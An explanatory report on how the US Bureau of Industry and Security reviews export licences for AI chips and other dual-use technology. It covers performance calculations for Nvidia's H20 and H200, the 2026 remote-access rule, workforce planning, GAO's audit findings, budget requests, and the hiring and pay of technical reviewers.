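# Technical expertise in government for reviewing AI and dual-use technology licences

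## What a licence review involves and where technical knowledge is needed

Dual-use technology is goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced semiconductors and radars. Governments control trade in it with a control list, which describes the items that concern them, and with export licences, each of which permits a particular export of a controlled item to a particular recipient.

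In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list and issues the licences. Many entries use measurements to define what they cover. For example, one entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* covers high-speed pulse generators, which BIS controls to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It applies to devices that deliver more than 6 volts into a load of less than 55 ohms, with a pulse that rises in under 500 picoseconds. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Classifying an item means deciding which entry, if any, covers it. An item within BIS's authority that matches no entry is labelled EAR99.

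Within BIS, the Export Administration division writes the rules and reviews applications, while a separate division investigates violations. A licensing officer examines each application, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make an independent recommendation, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of BIS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress. Defense concentrates on national security, regional stability and encryption, and Energy on nuclear non-proliferation. State covers a wider range of issues, including missiles, crime control and sanctions. BIS controls advanced AI chips for reasons of regional stability and anti-terrorism, which fall mainly to Defense and State, though all three departments may review any application. Each department may also tell BIS which types of application it does not need to see.

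### From filing to decision

A US exporter that wants to sell Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models, to a data-centre operator in China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. Executive Order 12981 of December 1995 set the review procedure, and its time limits are in section 750.4 of the export regulations. The text of BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* in force on 1 March 2026 requires BIS to resolve every application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of registering it. The limits for the individual stages add up to exactly 90 days. A BIS rule on advanced chips in November 2026 amended ten parts of the regulations, but not part 750.

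| Stage | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the reviewing agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The agencies send their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
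| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

In the first nine days, the licensing officer must determine what the item is and whether the exporter has classified it correctly. For the H200, the officer works out its performance from a datasheet. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS for a classification beforehand, and BIS has 14 days to answer.

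Classification is harder when the exporter does not know what the chip can do. A foundry manufactures other companies' designs and may never see a finished product's specifications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under the control unless they can show otherwise. They can do this with a datasheet from an approved designer or, in some cases, an estimate that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can make the estimate by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit), or by running design-verification software on the design file. BIS narrowed these options in November 2026, but an official checking such an estimate still needs to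 understand chip design and manufacturing.

Once the file reaches the reviewing agencies, they mainly assess what the recipient could do with the item. An agency has 10 days to point out missing information and 30 to make its recommendation. To recommend denial, it must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation. If it sends nothing in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. An agency with nobody free to assess a large order of AI chips within a month therefore loses its chance to influence the decision.

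For some technologies, the agencies can pool their specialists in standing groups chaired by the State Department. These groups cover missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. The regulation lists no such group for semiconductors or AI, so on the H200 application each agency relies more on the expertise it can find itself.

The agencies can assess some aspects of a recipient without engineering knowledge. BIS weighs the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, and it can order a pre-licence check on the recipient abroad. Ownership also matters. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe BIS guidance of May 2026 under which a subsidiary in a third country needs a licence for advanced chips if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The agencies need technical knowledge to judge what work a given number of chips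 would support, and whether a civilian cloud operator could prevent a military customer from using them.

The agencies can also recommend approval with conditions. To set them, the reviewer has to know which restrictions would reduce the risk and whether anyone could detect a breach. A ban on military users, for example, does little if the operator rents out computing time and does not know who its customers are.

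If the agencies disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body. Its chair considers their recommendations, hears the applicant in person if the applicant wishes to add anything, and decides alone. The two bodies above it, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and the Review Board, decide by majority vote, and appeals to either must cite a legal basis. An appeal to the Advisory Committee must be signed by a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post, and an appeal to the Review Board or the President must be signed by the head of the agency. Each vote must take place within 11 days, which leaves senior officials little time to commission new analysis, so an agency with a technical objection does best to have it in the file by day 39.

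The 90-day clock stops during delays the applicant has agreed to and while the applicant answers a reviewing agency's request for information. It can also stop for pre-licence checks, assurances from a foreign government and notice to Congress. A difficult application can therefore take much longer than three months and still meet the legal limit.

When BIS intends to deny a licence, it must tell the applicant within 5 days of the decision and say what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider. Identifying those changes takes technical knowledge, because they may include a less capable chip or a smaller order. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant it has changed its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

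### Measuring an H20 and an H200

AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, whose present structure dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations. Datasheets normally include that doubling, so a reviewer can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the inputs. The reviewer uses the highest result if a chip works at several bit lengths, and adds up the results if it has several processing units.

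Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market by cutting down a more powerful design. Tom's Hardware lists the chip's speed as 296 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The sixteen-bit rate of 148 trillion gives the same TPP.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations per second for the H200, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix. BIS counts only the rate for dense matrices, with nothing skipped, which for this chip is half the advertised rate, or 1,979 trillion. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A reviewer who used the advertised rate would wrongly get 31,664.

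| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense eight-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| TPP as a share of the 4,800 threshold | 49% | 330% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |

In the control-list text that BIS published in February 2025, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, and the H200 is far above that threshold. Chips from 2,400 up to 4,800 fall under 3A090.b if their performance density is also high enough. The H20 is 32 points below that range. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list new performance thresholds among the main changes that BIS made in November 2026.

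A further test covers smaller chips with high performance for their size. BIS calculates performance density by dividing TPP by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more comes under the entry if its density reaches 3.2, and under the stricter part at 5.92. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so it stays below 3.2 only if its die area is more than 740 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia designed it to meet both limits. Cutting down a large chip lowers its performance density because performance falls while the die area stays the same.

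Published comparisons differ because there are several thresholds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H200 at almost ten times the current threshold. That is correct for the 1,600 threshold, but the H200 is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

The TPP formula leaves out memory bandwidth, which matters just as much to a reviewer. TPP is a theoretical peak for arithmetic, and a chip can do arithmetic only as fast as data reaches it from memory. This matters a lot when a company runs a finished language model, which AI engineers call inference. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth, and more than the H100, an older and otherwise much stronger Nvidia chip. For work limited by memory speed, the H20 is much closer to the H200 than their TPPs suggest. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* records that the H20 needs a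 licence for China even though it falls below the performance thresholds, so an exporter cannot tell from the performance calculations alone whether it has to apply.

BIS has since added memory bandwidth to its rules for reviewing applications. Until January 2026 it reviewed H200 exports to China under a presumption of denial, meaning refusal by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. An error over sparsity, giving the mistaken TPP of 31,664, would disqualify it and put the application under the wrong policy.

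The performance of a cluster is harder to reduce to a number. Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, more than one H200, but how well they work together depends on the connections between them and on the software. The January 2026 policy requires the applicant to state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other hardware, but sets no ceiling on it. Reviewers have to judge what a buyer could build with a given bandwidth.

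Reviewing one application under the same policy can require several kinds of knowledge. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity from them, and that the total TPP it ships to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers who would use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the performance of each shipment, though it may test a sample. Checking all this takes expertise in chip supply and cloud security, as well as the ability to read a datasheet. Even with the laboratory measuring performance, BIS must judge whether the laboratory is competent, and test results cannot show what the buyer will do with the chips.

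### Chips, remote access and model weights

A company in China can use chips it does not own by renting computing time in a data centre elsewhere, and for years BIS treated this as outside its rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity is not exporting anything, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

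BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that position considerably. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, which 758 H200s are enough to cross if their individual TPPs are added together. The requirement can also arise after the sale if the data centre takes on such customers.

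Reviewers of these applications have to understand data centres as well as chips. BIS adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A reviewer has to decide whether two sites on the same network qualify. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The same chips can train a language model, so the reviewer needs a way to tell the two uses apart.

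The legal basis is less settled than the thresholds. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation. BIS (2026) announced the rule as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, though BIS's licensing officers will have to apply it.

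Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, according to Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace it, and BIS said it would not enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule remained formally in place until the November 2026 rule rescinded it and deleted 4E091, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms.

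Reviews of chip exports can still involve model weights. Under the January 2026 policy, an applicant whose Chinese buyer rents out computing power must verify that the buyer will not pass weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises the transfer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the remote-access control also applies when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A reviewer of a hardware application may therefore have to consider who will receive the models trained on it.

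Testing a model before its release is different from licensing it. Testers, including those at government institutes in the United States and Britain, run a model to find out what it can do, while a licensing agency decides whether to permit a transfer to a particular recipient. Test results could help the agency decide, but testing does not itself authorise an export. Export licences also do not cover a model's public release at home, so any requirement for government approval before such a release would have to come from other law.

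## Working out how many reviewers are needed and with what skills

An application for AI chips may need one person who can read a datasheet, another who knows how data centres work and a third who can trace a company's owners. An agency with tens of thousands of applications a year has to turn such needs into a number of posts and a description of the people who should fill them, a task known as workforce planning. The US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal staffing, advises agencies to plan two to three years ahead. GAO holds that an agency cannot plan without first analysing its workload, including what its staff do, how often and how long it takes.

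### From applications to posts

The planner begins by listing the activities. A licensing officer checks applications, answers classification requests, prepares disputed cases for the Operating Committee and advises investigators. For each activity, the planner counts the cases in a year and multiplies by the average hours per case. Adding up the results gives the total casework, and one division gives the staff:

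Reviewers needed = total hours of casework ÷ productive hours per reviewer

A reviewer working 40-hour weeks is paid for 2,080 hours a year, but holidays, sickness, training and meetings take up many of them. A planner who assumes 1,500 productive hours leaves 580 hours, or fourteen and a half weeks, for everything other than casework.

The number of hours each case takes is the hardest figure to obtain. Statistics on processing times do not provide it, because an application can wait with an agency for 30 days but take only three hours of work. The agency needs timesheets, or a sample of cases in which reviewers record their time. These records should also show how long reviewers spend searching separate information systems, since better access to those systems could save that time without hiring.

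Suppose that an agency receives 30,500 applications a year, which is within the range that BIS has handled. The hours and shares here are assumptions. In the first case, 80% of applications are routine and take 3 hours each, 15% take 12 hours, and the hardest 5% take 60 hours. In the second case, the hardest share doubles to 10% and the routine share falls to 75%.

| Type of application | Hours each | Applications, first case | Total hours, first case | Applications, second case | Total hours, second case |
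|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3 | 24,400 | 73,200 | 22,875 | 68,625 |
| Intermediate | 12 | 4,575 | 54,900 | 4,575 | 54,900 |
| Hard | 60 | 1,525 | 91,500 | 3,050 | 183,000 |
| All | | 30,500 | 219,600 | 30,500 | 306,525 |
| Reviewers needed | | | 146 | | 204 |

The agency needs 58 more reviewers in the second case, an increase of 40%, although it receives no more applications. Hard applications already take up 42% of the hours in the first case. A planner who assumed that every application took the median time of 3 hours would conclude that 61 reviewers were enough.

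Small errors in the time estimates for common cases matter too. If routine applications take 4 hours instead of 3, the agency needs 16 more reviewers, while a ten-hour error in the estimate for hard applications changes the number needed by only 10. The assumption about productive hours has a larger effect. The agency needs 169 reviewers at 1,300 productive hours per reviewer a year, and 129 at 1,700.

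The same arithmetic shows how many reviewers an agency can free by dropping licence requirements for low-risk exports. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to reduce unnecessary requirements and move staff to the riskiest transactions. In the example, removing half of the routine applications would free 24 reviewers, less than half the number the agency needs when the share of hard applications doubles.

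The formula gives the number of people at work, so the agency needs more posts than that to allow for vacancies. At the end of fiscal 2024, 14 of the 218 posts in Export Administration were vacant, or 6.4%. At that rate, an agency would need 156 posts to have 146 reviewers. It also needs some spare capacity, because applications do not arrive evenly and BIS has only nine days to check each one and refer it. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State must each do their own calculation, since their staff also put hours into the applications they review.

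### Mapping the skills

The calculation so far treats reviewers as interchangeable. That is reasonable for routine applications, but a hard application may need several specialists, and the planner has to divide the hours needed to review it among them.

Suppose that each of the 1,525 hard applications needs 12 of its 60 hours from someone who understands data centres. That comes to 18,300 hours a year, or the work of about 12 specialists. If the agency has only three, they can supply 4,500 hours, enough for 375 hard applications. The rest will wait or go ahead without a specialist's advice, even if the agency has all 146 reviewers in post.

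The planner then compares these needs with the skills of the present staff, and considers who could learn a missing skill and who is likely to leave. A skill that the agency needs for 200 hours a year would occupy 13% of one reviewer's time, so it would make more sense to train an existing reviewer or call on an outside expert than to hire a permanent specialist. At least two people should have each skill that is in regular use, because otherwise a single resignation can stop the work.

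### How a new rule changes the calculation

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a remote-access rule that added a type of application it had little experience with, because it had long treated rented computing power as outside its rules. Its reviewers need to understand networks, cloud services and machine learning to identify linked data centres and to recognise which recommender systems are exempt. A reviewer who can calculate an H200's performance may not have this knowledge.

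According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, companies have 60 days from the rule's publication, until mid-January 2027, to comment on it, and some have 90 days to comply with certain requirements. BIS's specialists will therefore have to read comments and answer exporters' questions in the same months as they receive the first applications. A staffing plan based only on the number of applications would leave out much of this work.

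Nobody can yet count a full year of applications under the rule, and exporters may in some cases avoid applying by turning away restricted customers, but a planner can still prepare a range. A low estimate of 100 applications a year would take 6,000 hours at the 60 hours assumed for a hard application, which is a year's work for 4 reviewers. A middle estimate of 300 would need 12 reviewers, and a high estimate of 1,000 would need 40. After a few months the agency can replace these guesses with its own counts and timesheets.

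When Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine suddenly created new work for BIS, Congress gave it $22 million in supplemental funds, some of which paid for 57 temporary posts. GAO found that over the next two fiscal years BIS moved 56 of the temporary staff into vacant permanent posts, 30 of them in Export Administration. The extra money let BIS bring people in quickly but did not increase the number of permanent posts for licensing.

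### What GAO found at BIS

In its June 2025 audit, GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The last plan for the whole bureau was a five-year budget strategy, produced in 2016 to guide staffing from fiscal 2018 to 2022. BIS based it on a workload assessment that covered activities, their frequency and the time they took, which is the method GAO recommends.

GAO read BIS's budget requests for those years and found no mention of the plan after fiscal 2017. BIS officials could not say whether anyone had used it later, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

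The workload changed a great deal in the meantime. GAO obtained these figures from BIS for Export Administration:

| Work completed | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Determinations of whether a transaction needed a licence | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Classification requests | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
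| Reviews of which agency controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |

Export Administration, part of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, had 217 posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. In 2013 there were 114 licence applications per post. Dividing the 2023 applications by the 2024 posts gives 174.

This ratio is crude, partly because many people in Export Administration do other work, such as writing rules and investigating imports. Some of the growth in applications came from firearms, because BIS took over the licensing of certain guns and ammunition from the State Department in 2020. Two activities in the table also shrank, but without the hours spent on each activity, it is impossible to tell how much of the extra work this offset. GAO criticised BIS's workload measures for omitting those hours. The figures show that BIS handled many more applications with almost the same number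 of posts, but not how many reviewers it lacked.

BIS as a whole grew much faster, from 403 posts to 585, with enforcement growing from 171 to 247. A new office that protects communications and information technology supplied in the United States received 104 posts, more than half of the total increase. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that office's workload and staffing needs in 2021, but its assessment did not cover licensing or export enforcement.

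At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 posts (about 9%) were vacant. Filling the 14 vacancies in Export Administration would have raised its staff by about 7%, far less than the growth in applications. These counts predate the departures of 2025 and 2026.

BIS gave GAO a more recent staffing estimate, dated March 2024, which called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS said that several offices had contributed to it and that the numbers came from a staffing model based on current workload, forecasts and staffing gaps. GAO asked for the underlying analysis, but the material it received did not include the model. BIS also described the numbers as highly preliminary, so GAO left them out of its report. The estimate may have been sound, but neither GAO nor Congress could check its assumptions about hours or the mix of cases.

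BIS officials told GAO that they planned only one year at a time because an unstable budget discouraged longer forecasts, and that legal limits on spending often led BIS to cut its requests substantially. A workforce plan would let Congress see the difference between what BIS needed and what it felt able to request, though it would not remove those limits. BIS gave GAO no analysis of how it had reached the number of posts in its annual requests.

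GAO recommended that BIS develop a long-term plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. But in December 2025, Commerce told GAO it did not plan to respond further to any of the audit's recommendations. GAO still considers the recommendation valid and listed it as open in April 2026. BIS may have done some planning internally since then, but it has not shown GAO a plan that would satisfy the recommendation.

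### The 2026 budget and the 2027 request

For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), BIS requested $303 million and 830 posts. The 830 included 245 additional posts, 226 for enforcement and 19 for Export Administration. Congress provided $235 million. Enforcement received an estimated $122 million of this, compared with the $192 million requested, and Export Administration received $82 million, compared with the $80 million requested.

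The budget that the White House (2026) published in April proposes $450 million for fiscal 2027, 91% more than the year before. It divides BIS's spending as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025, actual | 2026, estimate | 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and policy | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Export Administration | 75 | 82 | 118 |
| Export enforcement | 91 | 122 | 301 |
| Total | 196 | 235 | 450 |
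| Staff, in full-time equivalents | 497 | 629 | 1,051 |

Enforcement would receive $179 million of the $215 million increase, or 83%. Export Administration would receive the other $36 million. Its budget would grow by 44%, but its share of BIS's spending would fall from 35% to 26%.

An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, puts the enforcement budget at about $255 million, but the budget document and the July testimony of BIS's head both give $301 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) gives a total of 1,077 posts, quoting BIS's request. This is higher than the 1,051 in the table because a post that is vacant for part of the year counts as less than one full-time equivalent.

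Most of Export Administration's increase is for work other than reviewing licence applications. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that $11.7 million would pay for 38 engineers and technical experts to support enforcement cases by assessing the technology involved and determining whether an export had needed a licence. A further $20 million would go to investigations under Section 232, which allows the President to impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. According to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), the request includes 40 new analysts for that work and does not mention the existing backlog of licence applications.

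The 38 engineers could still help licensing indirectly. Deciding whether a seized chip needed a licence takes much the same knowledge as classifying one before export. More staff for enforcement cases could therefore mean fewer interruptions for licensing officers, depending on how many cases the new agents bring.

In its fiscal 2026 request, BIS reported that 33 technical staff in Export Administration supported about 150 criminal investigators, or one for every 4.5, which it rounded to one for every five. It asked for 193 more investigators and, to keep the ratio similar, at least 19 more technical staff. But 19 more would make 52 technical staff for 343 investigators, or one for every 6.6. Keeping to one for every five would have taken 36 more technical staff, nearly twice as many as BIS requested.

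The 2027 request has the same weakness. BIS wants 290 more agents and 38 more engineers, or one engineer for every 7.6 new agents. At one for every five, it would need 58. If the new agents each produce as many cases as the present ones, engineers will have to work faster or take time from other duties, including licence applications. BIS may expect fewer cases per agent, which would reduce the demand, but a plan still has to set staffing for the two divisions together because agents' cases add to engineers' work.

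BIS based its case for more enforcement staff on a measured workload. In its 2026 request, it calculated that its field agents handled 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled 6 to 10. It expected 193 more agents to bring its caseload into that range. If 150 investigators have 23 cases each, adding 193 agents would reduce the load to about 10 cases per agent, provided that the total number of cases does not grow. BIS gave no such figure for licensing officers. It called estimates of Export Administration's workload "challenging" because volumes depend on factors outside its control, although it had estimated the enforcement workload, which depends on the number of export violations and so is also outside its control.

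The House Appropriations Committee supported the full request. Its May 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), would give BIS $450 million as a single sum, without dividing it between enforcement and licensing. The bill will not become law until both chambers pass it and the President signs it.

The administration prepared the request at least seven months before BIS issued the remote-access rule. Kessler described the 38 engineers as support for enforcement and did not say how many would know about data centres or cloud services. Unless BIS assigns some of them to licensing, it will have to review the new applications with its existing staff, borrow specialists or wait for a later budget.

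## Hiring technical staff and keeping them

After Congress funds a technical post, BIS still has to describe the job, find a qualified candidate, get them a security clearance and teach them the export regulations. Candidates can drop out at any of these stages, and those who get through can often earn more in industry.

### From job description to first day

The manager begins with a position description, which lists the job's duties. Personnel specialists then classify the job by assigning it to an occupational series, such as 0854 for computer engineers, and to a grade on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees. The scale has 15 grades, with 10 steps in each.

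The position description affects who applies and what work the agency can later expect of them. Accounts already differ on the 38 engineers that BIS requested for fiscal 2027. Sheppard Mullin describes them as expert witnesses for criminal prosecutions, while *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027* (Easterling, 2026) lists them as engineers for licence determinations and technical testimony. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* links the money for them to stronger licensing reviews. An engineer who testifies well in court may not want to spend most of the year reading datasheets. If BIS wants the engineers to help with licence applications, it should include that work in the position description before it advertises.

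The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertised two posts at grade 12 or 13, paying $102,415 to $158,322 a year, and was open to applications for one week in May 2026. The engineers would mainly look for weaknesses in communications and information technology, which is closer to supply-chain security than to licence review. But they would also write technical papers for interagency committees and help decide which technologies Commerce should control. A licensing engineer at the same grade would be on the same pay scale.

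Applicants needed an engineering degree or an accepted substitute. For example, someone with a degree in computer science or mathematics could qualify after a year of professional engineering work under supervision. Applicants for grade 12 also needed a year's experience evaluating at least one relevant technology, and those for grade 13 at least two technologies. These rules suit a chip or network engineer better than a machine-learning researcher who has never worked under a professional engineer. An agency that wants the researcher can classify the post as computer science or data science instead, but it has to decide this before it advertises the job.

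In ordinary competitive hiring, the agency announces the job, assesses and ranks the applicants, and gives preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets it skip the ranking and the preference when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has found a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. BIS used direct-hire authority for the computer engineers, but its notice was open only to current federal employees and some whose jobs the government had cut, which excluded engineers at companies such as Nvidia. Recruiting inside government can save time, since some applicants already hold a clearance, but it adds no expertise to the government as a whole.

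Even under direct hire, applicants had to complete an online assessment, for which BIS told them to set aside at least three hours. Those selected would also need a background investigation, a drug test and a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. Applicants had to be US citizens, which excludes many of the foreign engineers who work in the American chip industry. BIS would not pay for new hires to move to Washington.

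The average federal hire took about 101 days in fiscal 2023, against a government target of 80. A new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in late 2024, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. If an agency takes two months to choose someone and then waits eight months for the clearance, it fills the post ten months after advertising it. On that timetable, an engineer whose job BIS advertised on 19 November 2026, when the remote-access rule took effect, would start in September 2027.

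A licensing agency can shorten the wait for new engineers by identifying which tasks need the highest clearance. Calculating a chip's total processing performance from a datasheet does not require access to intelligence, though assessing a Chinese buyer may. A new engineer could start on classification requests and move on to harder applications once cleared.

New engineers also need training, because few of them will know the control list or have written a recommendation that can survive an appeal. If a new reviewer works at half speed for the first six months, the agency loses three months of work, plus the time experienced colleagues spend teaching. It loses the same again each time it replaces a reviewer.

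### The pay gap

The salary range in the BIS notice started at $102,415, about a third below the median for US computer hardware engineers, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at $155,020 in May 2024. The top of the range was slightly above that median.

However, agencies normally appoint new employees at the first step of a grade, which for grade 13 in Washington is about $121,800. They can offer a higher step to a candidate with superior qualifications. Otherwise, an employee needs 18 years of satisfactory work to climb from step 1 to step 10. A grade 13 engineer hired at step 1 today would therefore reach the $158,322 in the notice in 2044, not counting general pay rises.

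The people best able to assess advanced chips are also paid well above the median. In 2025 Nvidia commonly advertised base salaries of $184,000 to $287,500 for senior engineers, plus company shares. The bottom of that range is 16% above the highest salary BIS offered. AI laboratories advertised more than $300,000 for research engineers. A senior engineer who moved from Nvidia to BIS would usually take a large pay cut, although many of the industry jobs are in California, where living costs are high, and government offers more security and a better pension than most technology companies.

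### Ways to pay more

Direct hire speeds up recruitment but does not change the salary. To pay more, an agency needs one of several other powers, each with its own salary cap.

OPM can set special pay rates for occupations in which agencies struggle to recruit. An employee receives the special rate or the ordinary rate with its regional supplement, whichever is higher. In Washington the supplement adds about a third to basic pay, so a special rate raises a BIS engineer's pay only if it exceeds basic pay by more than that. Special rates also cannot take anyone's pay above a general limit, which was $195,200 in 2025.

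An agency can normally pay an individual employee a retention bonus of up to 25% of salary if the employee would otherwise be likely to leave federal service and either has unusually high qualifications or meets a special need. For an engineer at the top of grade 13, the maximum bonus is $39,580, which brings the total to about $197,900, within the pay range for a senior job at Nvidia. An engineer at the bottom of the grade would get about $152,000 including the bonus. But the agency has to predict who will leave. If it waits until someone has an outside offer, it may be too late, and colleagues learn that looking for another job is the way to get a rise.

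The Department of Homeland Security went further and built a separate pay system for its cybersecurity staff. The system sets salaries by skill instead of General Schedule grade, and can pay up to the Vice President's salary. Congress authorised it in 2014, but the department did not open it to applicants until November 2021. Seven years of preparation may be worthwhile for a department with thousands of cybersecurity posts, but would be hard to justify for BIS, which needs a few dozen specialists.

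Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests AI models, adds a technical allowance to the civil service salary. In 2025 it advertised most of its technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 including the allowance. The upper figure, about $190,000, was more than BIS offered its computer engineers but well below what the leading AI companies pay. Because the allowance is added to salaries on the ordinary grades, the government did not have to redesign its pay scale.

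Higher pay for a few specialists can also cause resentment among their colleagues. A licensing officer with 15 years' experience may know far more about the regulations than a newly hired AI researcher who earns $50,000 more. If the officer resigns over the pay gap, the loss of that knowledge may cancel out the benefit of hiring the researcher.

### The BIS STRENGTH Act

U.S. Representatives Jefferson Shreve, a Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, introduced the *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) in January 2026 to give BIS its own hiring power. The bill would let the Under Secretary who heads BIS appoint up to 25 highly qualified experts at a time from outside the civil service. They would become federal employees, unlike specialists who remain on a company's or university's payroll.

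BIS would first study which gaps in expertise it had struggled to fill through the civil service and which of them limited its work. Under the bill, BIS "may" conduct this study each year, but in practice it would have to, because it could appoint only people with expertise a study had identified. It would then have to report to Congress within 180 days of the act becoming law, and every year after that.

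The Under Secretary could appoint these experts without the competitive examinations and veterans' preference that apply to ordinary posts, and set their salaries outside the General Schedule. Basic pay could go up to the maximum for senior-level federal employees plus the regional supplement. In 2025 that maximum was $207,500 before the supplement, or $225,700 at agencies whose appraisal systems OPM had certified. Even the lower figure is 31% more than the top salary in the May 2026 notice. Salary and bonuses together could not exceed what the Vice President earns.

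The bill does not name the occupations and would let the Under Secretary choose them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects BIS to hire semiconductor engineers, AI researchers and cybersecurity analysts. The bill reserves none of the 25 posts for licensing, so BIS could assign all of them to enforcement.

Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in August 2026. The U.S. Senate's *BIS STRENGTH Act* has the same limit of 25 experts and the same pay ceiling, but differs in several details:

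| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the yearly study | Gaps in expertise | Gaps in "uncommon, special knowledge, skills, and expertise" |
| Longest service | 5 years, plus 1 more if national security or foreign policy requires it | 5 years |
| Assessment of BIS's long-term staffing needs | Not required | Required in every report |
| Congressional committees that receive the report | 3 | 4 |
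| Ethics and conflict-of-interest laws | Not mentioned | Confirmed as still applying |

The staffing assessment is the most useful of the Senate's additions, because BIS has still not shown GAO a long-term workforce plan. The Senate text would require BIS to give Congress a yearly assessment of its long-term staffing needs across all of its export control work. This would fall short of a plan, and BIS could provide little detail, but Congress would at least have something to question.

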